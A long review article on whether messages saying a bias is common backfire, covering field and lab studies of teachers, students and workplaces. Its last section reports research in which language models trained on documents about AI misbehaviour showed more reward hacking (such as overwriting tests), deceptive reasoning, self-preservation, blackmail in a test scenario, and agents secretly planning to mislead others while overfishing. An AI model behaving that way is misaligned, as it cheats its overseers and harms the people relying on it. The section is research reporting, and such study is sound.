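| 1 | −0.01 | +0.26 |

Teachers without a measured bias favoured immigrant names after the general message, but stopped doing so once they learned that they had no measured bias. Teachers with strong associations treated the names equally after the general message and favoured immigrant names after learning their score. In both groups, teachers who thought they were biased seem to have compensated for it, whether or not they had been grading unfairly.

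Alesina and colleagues conclude that teachers with strong stereotypes "do not respond to generic debiasing", but their design can't show this because every teacher got the general message. Without the message, these teachers might have graded immigrants well below Italians, in which case it helped them a great deal. The message may also have had no effect on anybody. The researchers wanted a group that got no message but couldn't recruit enough teachers during the pandemic.

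We can try to fill the gap with the first experiment, in which a personal score worked better than nothing. If a general message works as well on average as a general message with a score, perhaps it also works better than nothing. This combines results from different teachers, one group grading its own pupils and the other grading strangers' answers for a gift card. It suggests that telling teachers "we all have biases" and asking them to be careful did no great harm, but it can't replace the missing group.

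### When people reject the feedback

People may resent personal feedback. Vitriol and Moskowitz (2021), in *Reducing defensive responding to implicit bias feedback*, tested a way to reduce that resentment, partly by telling people that the bias is common.

In the first of their four experiments, 478 white Americans took a version of the Implicit Association Test about race. Half of them then read that unconscious bias is "extremely common and is quite normal", that the overwhelming majority of people have it, and that people who know about their bias can control it. Everyone then got the same harsh verdict on their own unconscious bias, whatever their real score, and rated how credible, objective, valid and useful the test was. The researchers counted low ratings as defensiveness.

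The people who had read the passage were a little less defensive, scoring 4.74 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19, *p* = 0.044). They also acknowledged slightly more bias in themselves and others, but that difference could be due to chance. Both effects were statistically significant when Vitriol and Moskowitz pooled their experiments, which had 1,489 participants in total.

The measure of defensiveness is flawed because the feedback was false, and in the first two experiments the researchers had deliberately exaggerated it, so participants who doubted the test were right to do so. A passage that lowered their doubts may have made them more open to criticism or just more gullible. The researchers also didn't measure any decisions about other people. Someone can accept that she is biased without changing her behavior, like the employees in the bias training that Schmader and colleagues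 describe.

Still, these experiments give some support to the trainers' hope that people will admit a fault more readily if they hear that it is common. But Vitriol and Moskowitz warn that if a bias sounds universal, it may also sound acceptable, or too big for one person to do anything about, so they strongly emphasize the claim that people can control it. The passage in the first experiment made both claims, so that experiment can't show how either would work alone.

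### Four differences from the 2015 experiments

The table compares these studies with Duguid and Thomas-Hunt's on four points: whose bias people heard about, whether the information was personal, whether others could trace the behaviour to an individual, and whether anyone could hold that person to account.

| Study | Whose bias | Personal feedback or prevalence | Traceable behaviour | Accountable to |
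|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | Referees in the same league | Prevalence | Yes | League, players, press |
| Boring and Philippe | Earlier students at the same university | Prevalence with a request | No | Nobody |
| Alesina and colleagues, in schools | The teacher's own | Personal | Yes | School and families, as usual |
| Alesina and colleagues, online | Everyone's, plus the teacher's own for half | Prevalence with a request, plus personal for half | Only by researchers | Nobody outside the study |
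| Vitriol and Moskowitz | The participant's own (invented), plus most people's for half | Personal, plus prevalence for half | Only survey answers | Nobody |
| Duguid and Thomas-Hunt | People in general | Prevalence | Mostly only by researchers | Nobody outside the study |

Only the difference between personal feedback and information about prevalence has had a randomised test. In the online experiment with Italian teachers, adding a personal score to a general message made no difference on average. The referees and the French students also seem to have improved without individual feedback. Personal feedback may help the most biased people, but it probably isn't the main reason the field results look better.

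Nobody has directly tested van Andel and colleagues' view that people take a message more seriously when it concerns their own profession or university. That would require giving some people evidence about their own group and others the same evidence about strangers. Boring and Philippe leave open whether figures from another university would have worked.

Traceability and accountability may well explain the referees' behavior, since millions of people can watch their calls again, but they can't explain the behavior of the French students, whose ratings were anonymous and carried no consequences for them. The Italian teachers were partly accountable. Pupils and parents could see the grades they gave, but their own test scores were private, and they didn't know that the researchers would look at the grades. Pope and colleagues asked whether sharing evidence of bias privately would work as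 well as publishing it. The Italian result suggests that private information can at least change decisions, but no study has compared the two approaches, or told some people and not others that someone would check their decisions.

The field results also conflict less with the 2015 experiments than they seem to. Most of the field studies compare giving people information about bias with giving them none. Only two of the 2015 experiments, on an older person's day and on the job candidate, made the same comparison, so only those two directly contradict the field results. The Rotterdam trials also made this comparison and found no sign that the information backfired.

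Another explanation, not in the table, is that people in the field studies learned something they didn't know. Most adults have heard that people stereotype, but referees had probably never heard that race affected their foul calls, and the French students may not have known that women at their university got lower ratings for equal results. In the online experiment, about 80% of the Italian teachers had guessed that they were less biased than their scores indicated, and seeing their scores led mainly these teachers to give immigrant names better relative grades. This is the closest anyone has come to testing the explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The teachers who underestimated their bias were largely the ones with the highest scores, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they responded to the surprise or to the severity of the result.

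## Adding an explicit moral norm, 2012 to 2024

Speakers who call a bias common usually add that it is wrong. According to *Creating an inclusive social climate with social norms messaging*, campaigns for healthy eating or public transport tell people that the behaviour is right and that most of their peers do it, whereas diversity campaigns usually tell people that prejudice is wrong and that most people discriminate. Campaigners presumably hope that calling prejudice wrong will cancel any encouragement people take from hearing that it is common.

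Researchers and trainers often fail to distinguish three ways of adding a moral point. An instruction, such as "you should not stereotype", gives only the speaker's own view. An approval message, such as "most people here think stereotyping is wrong", reports a moral norm. An effort message, as in the 2015 stereotyping experiments, reports what others try to do. It also suggests that they disapprove of stereotyping, since people seldom struggle against a habit they think is fine.

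Instructions have had mixed results. "Please don't" signs did best in both American parks, but the admonition in the stereotyping experiments and the request-only email in France showed no clear benefit. Leoniak and Cwalina (2019) compared a bare request with an approval message and a descriptive norm in two field experiments (samples of 710 and 1,792) on whether people switched off restroom lights. In men's restrooms, the approval message produced higher compliance in both experiments. In the larger experiment, the descriptive norm's effect on men depended on whether cues in the room agreed with it, presumably because a sign about how many people turn off the light is less persuasive when the last visitor left it on. Women in that experiment responded equally to the approval message and the descriptive norm.

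So a report of what others approve of can be more effective than a request. But people gain little from leaving a light on, and these signs encouraged turning lights off without saying that leaving them on was common.

### When people approve of one thing and do another

Smith, Louis and colleagues (2012), in *Congruent or conflicted?*, varied approval and prevalence independently. According to a summary by NAAEE, an association for environmental education, 162 university students saw the results of an invented survey of energy saving on campus. The reported share of their peers who saved energy was either 82% or 22%, and the share who approved of saving it was either 85% or 23%. The students then rated how likely they were to save energy themselves.

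Students' intentions to save energy were strongest when they read that most of their peers saved energy and that most approved of saving it. If either figure was low, intentions were no stronger than when both were low. Reading that 85% of their peers approved of saving energy therefore did not strengthen students' intentions if they also read that 78% failed to save it. Smith and colleagues found the same pattern in Britain and China.

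This fits poorly with the numerical sketch at the beginning, which assumed that a moral norm halves the weight people give to what others do. In these experiments, the share of students who saved energy mattered more when peers approved. The difference between 82% and 22% affected only students who had read that their peers approved.

Every student read one figure of each kind, so the experiment can't show whether the mixed message was worse than no message. A later study, *How negative descriptive norms for healthy eating undermine the effects of positive injunctive norms* (Staunton and colleagues, 2014), had a control group. The researchers gave 119 Australian students a sheet with six government guidelines on healthy eating. Some sheets added that most students at the university approved of the guidelines, some added that most "do not incorporate the 6 guidelines into their regular daily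 diet", some added both statements, and the control group's sheets added neither. Both statements were true, according to a pilot survey. The students then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to follow all six guidelines for the next two weeks.

Neither statement had a significant effect on average. But among students who had read that most of their peers ate badly, those who also read that their peers approved of eating well had weaker intentions (β = −0.27, *p* = 0.014). The table converts the published coefficients into approximate differences from the control group, in points on the seven-point scale.

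| Added to the guidelines | Difference in intention from control |
|---|---|
| Most students approve of them | +0.5 |
| Most students don't follow them | +0.5 |
| Both statements | −0.4 |

The gap of about 0.9 points between the bottom two rows is the significant result. Peters cites the study as showing that students who got both statements had weaker intentions than controls, but the researchers didn't report a test of that comparison. By a rough calculation, the 0.4-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

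The result is fragile in other ways too. Each group had only about 30 students. The analysis also adjusted for the students' attitudes and sense of control, which the researchers measured after the students had read the sheets. The messages may have changed either of these, so adjusting for them could distort the estimate of the messages' effect. At the end, the students could choose chocolate or sweets, fruit, both or neither as a reward, and the messages had no significant effect on their choice.

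Staunton and colleagues show that an approval message can fail to counteract the effect of a prevalence message, and may even make it worse. One possible reason is that the two messages together suggest that following the guidelines is very hard, since even people who believe in them don't manage it. Another, suggested in *Do As We Say and As We Do* (Smith and Louis, 2008), is that when a group approves of something but doesn't do it, members may learn that it is acceptable not to act on their principles.

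In the littered car park, by contrast, sweeping rubbish into piles reduced littering even though there was still plenty of rubbish. Staunton and colleagues point out that the disapproval there could have come from cleaners or the authorities, while the litter came from visitors. Nothing suggested that the visitors who littered also disapproved of it, so they didn't look like hypocrites. Messages about bias are more like the eating study, because "most people think it's wrong" and "most people do it" describe the same people. No experiment has tested whether this difference matters.

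### When conflict spurs people to act

Smith and Louis had earlier found that a conflict between the two norms could motivate people. They asked 185 Australian students about a petition against a proposal for full-fee university places. The students read that their peers mostly approved or disapproved of signing, and that most did or didn't sign. According to Staunton and colleagues' summary, students were most likely to sign when they read that their peers approved but didn't sign.

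In a second study, with 238 students, the petition was about comprehensive exams, which nobody was seriously proposing. Here the same conflict discouraged people from acting. Smith and Louis had expected the effect to depend in this way on how important the issue was to students. A student who cares about fees may feel she has to act because others won't, whereas a student who doesn't care about exams takes others' inaction as permission to do nothing.

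If that is right, hearing that bias is common but widely condemned could motivate people who see prejudice as a serious moral matter and discourage the rest. That would fit the Italian teachers, since those who believed in equal access to jobs responded most to their own test scores. But the petition results may not apply to bias, because a signature counts for more when few others sign, whereas a manager's fair judgement of a job candidate is worth the same to the candidate however many other managers are unfair. The two petition studies also differed in ways other than the importance of the issue, which was not randomly assigned.

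Which kind of norm people follow may also depend on their state of mind. McDonald and Crandall (2015) review experiments by Jacobson and colleagues in which exhausted people conformed less to what others approved of and more to what others did. A manager reading job applications at the end of a long day might remember that everyone is biased and give little weight to the disapproval of bias. Peters cites a meta-analysis of 297 studies of consumers in which descriptive norms generally had stronger effects on behaviour than prescriptive ones. Neither finding comes from research on prejudice.

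### Does common come to mean acceptable?

A message about what people approve or disapprove of might also fail because hearers don't believe it. If people take what is common as a guide to what is right, telling them that nearly everyone stereotypes makes it harder for them to believe that people disapprove of it.

Peters describes an experiment by Roberts and colleagues (2019) with adults and with children aged four to nine. Participants learned about two groups of invented creatures, Hibbles and Glerks. In one version, Hibbles usually made babies smile and Glerks usually made them cry. Participants then judged a single creature that made babies cry. They tended to condemn it less if it was a Glerk, whose group commonly did this, than if it was a Hibble.

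They also tended to think worse of a creature that made babies smile when the rest of its group didn't. This suggests people treat a group's habits as rules for its members, even when the habits are unkind and the people judging are outsiders.

People may instead have been judging the creature's character. A Hibble that makes babies cry has chosen cruelty with no example to follow, while a Glerk may just be going along with the others. People could reasonably think the Hibble has a worse character without thinking that making babies cry is any more acceptable among Glerks. Researchers would have to ask about the act as well as the creature to tell which judgment people were making. Even a judgment only about character could matter for prejudice, because someone who expects others to excuse him has less to fear from showing a bias.

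The eating study includes a small direct test of whether people infer that what is common is right. Staunton and colleagues asked students how likely it was that most of their peers thought they should follow the guidelines. Among students who hadn't read the approval message, the average was 4.17 for those told that most peers didn't follow the guidelines and 4.48 for those not told this. Among those who had read it, the averages were 5.12 and 5.19. Both differences are in the direction this inference would produce, but the overall effect was well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.62). The approval message did raise students' belief that their peers approved of following the guidelines, from 4.63 to 5.16.

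The students in that study therefore mostly believed what they read about approval, but it didn't strengthen their intentions. In this case at least, the prevalence message doesn't seem to have worked by making students disbelieve the moral norm. It may have had little effect on perceived approval because it told students nothing new. They already thought most of their peers ate badly, and the message didn't measurably change that belief either.

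### Telling people that their peers support inclusion

A speaker can leave out the claim that a failure is common and report only what people approve of. The audience may not already know this, because people often underestimate how many others share their values. In *Diversity and inclusion have greater support than most Americans think* (2024), Isenberg and Brauer asked Americans whether they agreed with 15 statements in favour of diversity and what share of other Americans would agree. On average, 82% agreed, but people guessed 55%. The gap was 13 points in a sample that better matched the population and was asked about six statements.

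The more people underestimated this support, the less inclined they were to confront discrimination (*r* = −0.23). That correlation doesn't show that underestimating support caused the reluctance, so Isenberg and Brauer tried correcting people's estimates in two experiments with about 720 people in total. Participants played a game of spotting the lie among three statements. Through the game, some learned from national polls that a solid majority supports diversity, and others that support had grown. The control group read about life during the pandemic.

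Those who learned that most Americans support diversity valued workplace diversity more and reported stronger intentions to confront discrimination. The results for growing support were weaker. The game made the purpose less obvious than a poster would have, but all the outcomes were survey answers given straight after it. People who have just read about majority support for diversity may be more willing to say that they support it too.

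Isenberg and Brauer call their message a descriptive norm because it describes other people's attitudes. In the terms used here, it is mainly an approval message, since it reports what people favour but not how they treat one another. An audience could hear it without learning whether discrimination is rare or common.

The Wisconsin team used a broader message in six randomised trials with students at a large public university. A poster with photographs of students welcomed people from all backgrounds and reported that 93% of the students approached agreed. In a five-minute video, students said they enjoyed the diversity on campus, and experts said most students try to behave without prejudice. The experts acknowledged that blatant discrimination happens but attributed it to a minority. In the first five trials, the researchers combined measures of attitudes, feelings of belonging and similar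 outcomes into a score for how inclusive the climate was.

| Trial | Message | Comparison | Participants | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poster in a waiting room | Poster about flu vaccination | 139 | 0.38 |
| 2 | Posters in classrooms | No poster | 300 | 0.23 |
| 3 | Video on the first day of a course | No video | 329 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Video online | Video about cranberries | 147 | 0.64 |
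| 5 | Video in class | No video, or a video about bias | 628 | 0.20 against no video |

In Trials 2 and 3, the students answered the survey 10 to 12 weeks into the semester, so the effect was more than a brief wish to please the experimenter. In Trial 5, students from ethnic and religious minorities also reported that their classmates treated them more inclusively and with more respect. Their reports are better evidence of how the classmates behaved than the classmates' own reports would be. But the minority students had watched the video too, and it may have made them notice or remember friendly behaviour more.

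The last trial tested whether a short video affected grades in science and mathematics courses. In sections that didn't see the video, minority students averaged 83.7 and others 86.8. In sections that did, the averages were 86.5 and 86.6. The evidence that the video closed the gap is weaker than it looks from these averages. Instructors showed the video to whole sections, so differences between sections could account for part of the result. When the researchers allowed for this, they found a significant gap in the sections without the video and no significant gap in those with it. They didn't report whether the difference between the two gaps was significant.

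Trial 5 also bears on prevalence messages, because some classes watched a video about bias and everyday slights. The video was close to what many diversity trainers show, though it wasn't purely a statement that bias is common. Students who saw it scored slightly higher on the inclusion measure than students who saw no video, but the difference could be due to chance (*d* = 0.09, *p* = 0.25). The trial showed no sign of harm, although the researchers suggest that telling people their peers discriminate probably does harm. By a rough calculation, the effects of the two videos differed by only about one standard error.

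The main video contained approval, effort and a claim that a minority of people are responsible for discrimination. We can't tell which of these helped. In Trials 4 and 5, the video seemed to work by changing what students believed about their peers rather than about the university's commitment to diversity, but any of the three parts could equally well have done that.

Other campaigners may not be able to make the minority claim. The team says it chose its message partly because it had survey data to support it, whereas it couldn't verify that most people discriminate. But the data covered what students said about their attitudes and efforts. A majority can sincerely favour inclusion and still rate women's teaching lower, as the French students did.

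### A colleague who objects

People also learn what is acceptable by watching how others react. *Following Prejudiced Behavior, Confrontation Restores Local Anti-Bias Social Norms* (Li, Noland and Monteith, 2024) reports three experiments on this with 1,308 people. According to *Confronting workplace prejudice can reset social norms* (Dolan, 2024), participants in the first two heard a recording of co-workers discussing hiring in a break room. In some versions, a co-worker made a prejudiced remark about Mexican people, and then either nobody reacted, a colleague objected, or a colleague objected and others backed her up. Another version contained no such remark. The third experiment used written transcripts, dealt with prejudice against Black people, and included both Black and white participants.

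Listeners thought bias was more common and more acceptable at the company when nobody objected to the remark than when someone did. An objection returned perceived disapproval to the same level as when nobody had made the remark. In the second experiment, an objection also made listeners expect stronger sanctions for bias and intend to watch their own behaviour more closely.

These results support the idea that people infer approval from behaviour, but listeners who heard the remark pass without comment observed both one person's prejudice and everyone else's silence. They may have learned more from the silence, because colleagues who disapproved could have spoken.

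An objection from one colleague is a kind of instruction, since it gives only that person's view, but it changed what listeners thought the whole workplace approved of. Unlike an experimenter, a colleague belongs to the group and takes a social risk by speaking, so listeners can reasonably guess that others there would agree with her. Backing from other colleagues makes that agreement explicit, and Dolan reports that in the first experiment it brought perceived disapproval closer to normal.

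The experiments measured perceptions and intentions at an imaginary company, so they don't show that listeners went on to treat anyone better. Broader research on confrontation gives some reason to expect that they would. *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?* (2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that confronting prejudice reduces stereotyping and strengthens people's intentions to avoid expressing prejudice, but doesn't change the beliefs they report. Most of the studies it covers measured immediate effects on young white Americans in laboratories or online.

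The mechanism may have little to do with norms. In *From confronted to confronter?* (2025), white participants who had been challenged over prejudice felt bad about themselves and kept thinking about it, which helped explain why they later reported watching themselves and others for bias. Being challenged resembles personal feedback more than a statement about what most people approve of.

### What each addition has going for it

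| Addition | Outcomes with some support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the speaker | Theft of wood, straying from trails | No clear effect on student ratings, and no sign that it closes the gap between prevalence messages about stereotyping |
| Report that others approve or disapprove | Light-switching, survey answers about inclusion, possibly grades | Did nothing for intentions when people also heard that few of their peers acted accordingly |
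| Report that others try | Hiring judgements and a negotiation, compared with a high-prevalence message | Evidence from one team, and unclear whether it beats saying nothing |

The approval message has the broadest support, but nearly all of it comes from studies that didn't also tell people that the failure was common. In the crossed experiments on energy and eating, where people heard both messages, the approval message didn't cancel the effect of the prevalence message. Those experiments measured intentions to do something good and mildly inconvenient. Prejudice differs because people fear condemnation for it, so disapproval might have more influence.

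To separate the effects of the two claims, researchers would have to tell some participants that a bias is common, some that most people think it is wrong, some both and some neither, then have them all make a decision that affects someone. None of the stereotyping experiments did this, and the Wisconsin video combined its claims. The Ukrainian study of bribery came closest, by varying a moral appeal independently of messages about whether corruption was rising or falling.

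Such an experiment would need a large sample. Suppose a prevalence message alone increases bias by 0.3 standard deviations, and adding the moral norm cancels this completely. A study would need about 350 people in each of the four groups, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the cancellation. If the moral norm only halved the increase, the study would need about 5,600 people in total.

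## Language models trained on descriptions of AI failures, from 2025

Researchers can train several copies of a language model on different text, an experiment they can't run on copies of a person. Since 2025, a few teams have done this to test whether a model trained on many descriptions of AI systems cheating or deceiving people becomes more likely to do the same.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. If that text begins "You are an AI assistant" and then describes a dilemma, the model continues with what an AI assistant would plausibly do, based on those documents. If the AIs in the documents usually lie to avoid being shut down, lying is a plausible continuation. In post-training, developers use examples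 and rewards to turn the base model into a helpful assistant, which may or may not remove such tendencies.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), the DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, warned that training a model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of future AIs could push the model towards those goals. He called this self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers don't want, for example by deceiving them or seeking power. Some readers replied that a capable AI would discover deception for itself, even if its developers had removed descriptions of it from the training text. Turner answered that he was worried about what a model is inclined to do, not what it knows.

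Turner's evidence was thin at that point. One example came from an analysis of which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to keep running. The top passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the rebellious computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But Bronson Schoen pointed out in a reply that the next passage was about a man dying of thirst who meets a snake, so a model can pick up self-preservation from stories without computers. Turner called the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

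### Documents claiming that Claude always cheats

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had already published a preliminary experiment in January 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task's measure without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model might overwrite the tests that check its program instead of writing a program that works.

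The researchers used a language model to write two sets of fictional documents, one in which Claude "will ALWAYS reward hack when given the chance" and one in which it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms without showing anyone doing it. The researchers then trained copies of several base models on one set or the other and gave them tasks with opportunities to cut corners. They also tested the original models, which had been trained on neither set, as the equivalent of a no-message control. The table shows how often two of the most capable models hacked.

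| Base model | Neither set | "Always" documents | "Never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The "always" documents roughly doubled the rate of hacking, and the "never" documents lowered it a little. The pattern was less consistent in other models. One fairly large model didn't hack more often after training on the "always" documents, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

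Both sets of documents made the models reason more about how to maximise their reward. In the XL model, the share of answers with such reasoning rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after the "always" documents and to 2.2% after the "never" documents. Some of the "never" documents explained that serving the user is the best way to earn reward, which seems to have prompted the models to think about reward. Similarly, even encouraging anti-corruption messages in Lagos may have reminded people of bribery.

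Later training removed most of the harm. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models several kinds of realistic post-training, some based on example conversations and some on rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite tests, which had been rare even after the "always" documents (0.09% of cases against 0.02%), fell to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except under one method, where deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained under every method, though some may have been due to chance.

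A further experiment suggests that post-training can hide a tendency without removing it. After training on examples of helpful behaviour, all the models showed little sign of seeking reward. The researchers then put them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those that had seen the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

These documents did state how common a failure is, but only for one named model. This is closer to telling a person "you always cheat" than to telling her that most people cheat. The documents also claimed that hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward and that Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. A model could have learned from this that hacking earns reward, whether or not it learned that hacking is typical. The amount of text was also very large, at about 150 million tokens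 (words or pieces of words) in one block at the end of pretraining.

### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) controlled what models learned about AI from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. Of these, 500 billion were web text for pretraining, and the other 50 billion were more carefully selected text for a shorter stage called midtraining.

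The researchers trained the baseline model on ordinary text, including any text about AI. For a second model, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI, along with stories about hostile nonhuman minds. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in the misalignment documents and well in the alignment documents. Each kind, when added, made up about 1% of the training text.

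To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written thousands of synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

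The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before and after post-training. The later figures come from tests in which the prompt didn't tell the model to be an AI assistant or to behave well.

| Training text | Matched questions, before | Held-out questions, before | Matched questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text (baseline) | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
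| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misalignment documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

Before post-training, adding misalignment documents throughout the training data raised misaligned choices only from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. A model that guessed at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time, so neither rate shows much of a preference. The published margins of error, of one or two points, account for changes in prompt wording and answer order but not for differences between training runs, because the researchers could afford only one run of each model.

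The models trained on misalignment documents late in training give stronger evidence for Turner's hypothesis. They chose the misaligned answer well over half the time, more than guessing can explain, even on held-out questions. They were trained on only about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that got them throughout. So the timing of the documents matters a good deal, while the number matters less than one might expect.

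Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the matched questions and 18 on the others. This suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes a base model more likely to choose misaligned options. But because the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, favourable or not, the result can't show that descriptions of failure were responsible. On a separate personality test, the filtered model gave *more* answers typical of manipulative or callous people. The researchers think this is because it had learned little about how AI systems behave.

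The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and they worked without filtering. Part of this effect may have come from practice for the test, since for each matched question, about 2,800 documents showed an AI in a similar position making the right choice. Results on the held-out questions show that the model learned more than specific answers, although those questions had the same format and covered many of the same dangers. Longer fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, helped much less.

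Many of the alignment documents resemble the effort message about stereotyping, because the AI in them considers the misaligned option and then rejects it. The filtered model had seen few such decisions, good or bad. Tice and colleagues think this is why adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

### A reversal after post-training

All the models then received the same post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model that had been trained on misalignment documents throughout was less misaligned than the baseline, at 27% versus 35% on the matched questions and 19% versus 29% on the others.

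Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes the behaviour easier to target in post-training. They cite research that found something similar for toxic text. But this doesn't explain why the models given the documents late stayed about ten points worse than the baseline. The researchers also found that misaligned choices in the first model had dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misalignment documents, and they have no clear explanation for that either. Each model was trained only once, so the reversal could be due to chance.

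For comparison, OLMo 3, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned answer 15% of the time on the matched questions after its own post-training, and Llama 2, an older model, did so 44% of the time. Neither had been trained on the synthetic documents, so differences in ordinary training can matter as much as the documents did. Tice and colleagues used most of OLMo 3's post-training recipe but left out its final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. They acknowledge that their safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests, not with the deception and power-seeking in their test.

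### A larger model and more realistic tests

A model may act differently when it has tools and a long task than when it answers two-option questions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an attempt by Tomek Korbak and colleagues to reproduce the effect in conditions closer to commercial practice. They used three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' alignment documents, another on the same amount of Tice and colleagues' misalignment documents, and the third on neither. All three copies then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have masked the effect of the documents.

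As expected, the alignment-trained copy did best of the three models on Tice and colleagues' own questions, and the misalignment-trained copy did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

In more realistic tests, the models no longer ranked in the same order. Seven evaluations used chat-style prompts, some drawn from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to produce deception. The alignment-trained and misalignment-trained copies got similar scores on five. The alignment-trained copy did better in a scenario where a model could blackmail someone who plans to replace it, and the misalignment-trained copy did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of document. In the agentic tests, where models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding problems,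 average scores didn't differ significantly.

If documents about bad AIs can improve behaviour as much as documents about good ones, the model may be learning from their topic rather than from the behaviour they describe. OpenAI proposes that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. This salience hypothesis resembles the correction that diversity trainers hope for, and it would also fit the reversal that Tice and colleagues found. But OpenAI proposed it after the results, and the experiment was not designed to test it. A third set of documents on an unrelated subject would have helped show whether the topic mattered.

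The researchers list other reasons for caution. They tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Mixing the documents into pretraining from the start might have a longer-lasting effect. The extra documents may also have made the models better at recognising when they were being tested, in which case higher scores would not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily later examples can override what a model learned from documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by choosing the cheapest or by following a charter that shares out the work fairly. One model, with about 110 billion parameters, learned from 190 million tokens about the charter, then from 8,192 practice examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest.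 When the fair and cheapest crews later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

In conversation, however, the two versions explained and endorsed the charter about equally, so a developer who only asked them about their values would have missed the difference. A small amount of good training may override documents about misalignment, but a small amount of training that accidentally rewards cheating may also override good documents. The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from one run per condition. Baines and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic by Kutasov and colleagues, in which the benefits of documents about a model's intended principles survived reinforcement learning.

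### Depicted cases and stated prevalence

Tice and colleagues' misalignment documents describe one AI after another behaving badly, but they aren't prevalence messages because they don't claim that most AIs do so. They are more like a littered car park than a sign stating that many people litter. Adding more bad cases to the training data could teach a model that misbehaviour is common, just as seeing more litter can suggest that littering is common. It could equally teach the model how to misbehave, or reasons to do so.

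Stories can influence a model even when they aren't about AI. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on short synthetic stories in which one character helps another. When the helpers in the stories turned harmful after an insult, the AI assistant learned to do the same. To trace the assistant's behaviour to the stories, the researchers also gave helpers nonsensical habits, such as talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. An assistant may imitate a character because their roles are similar, even if no story describes how assistants usually behave.

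The closest thing to a prevalence message in training text comes from *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), but it is about the people who use AI, not AI itself. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on matched sets of documents about the same 1,625 everyday tasks. One set describes studies finding that "exploitation is the predominant goal" of users. For example, a researcher who asks for a literature review wants to mislead funders. In another set, the predominant goal is to help others.

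A model endorsed the antisocial account of users 64% of the time when 1% of its training tokens came from the antisocial documents, compared with 13% when it was trained on web text alone. Models trained entirely on antisocial documents inferred bad intentions from 78% of harmless requests, while the other models did so for at most 2%.

Agents trained on the antisocial documents also behaved worse themselves. In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake whose stock of fish doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each catches 10 tons a month, the stock recovers fully. Groups of five ordinary agents still had fish after the full twelve months. When the researchers replaced one of them with an agent trained on the antisocial documents, that agent caught 23 tons on average in the first month, and all 15 groups ran out of fish early. With an agent trained on the prosocial documents instead,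 14 of 15 groups had fish for the full twelve months.

This looks like conformity, although the documents were about human users and the agent is an AI. The agent could also have been acting defensively, since an agent that expects others to overfish has a reason to take its share first. Its private notes fit that explanation less well, because in every run it planned to mislead the others.

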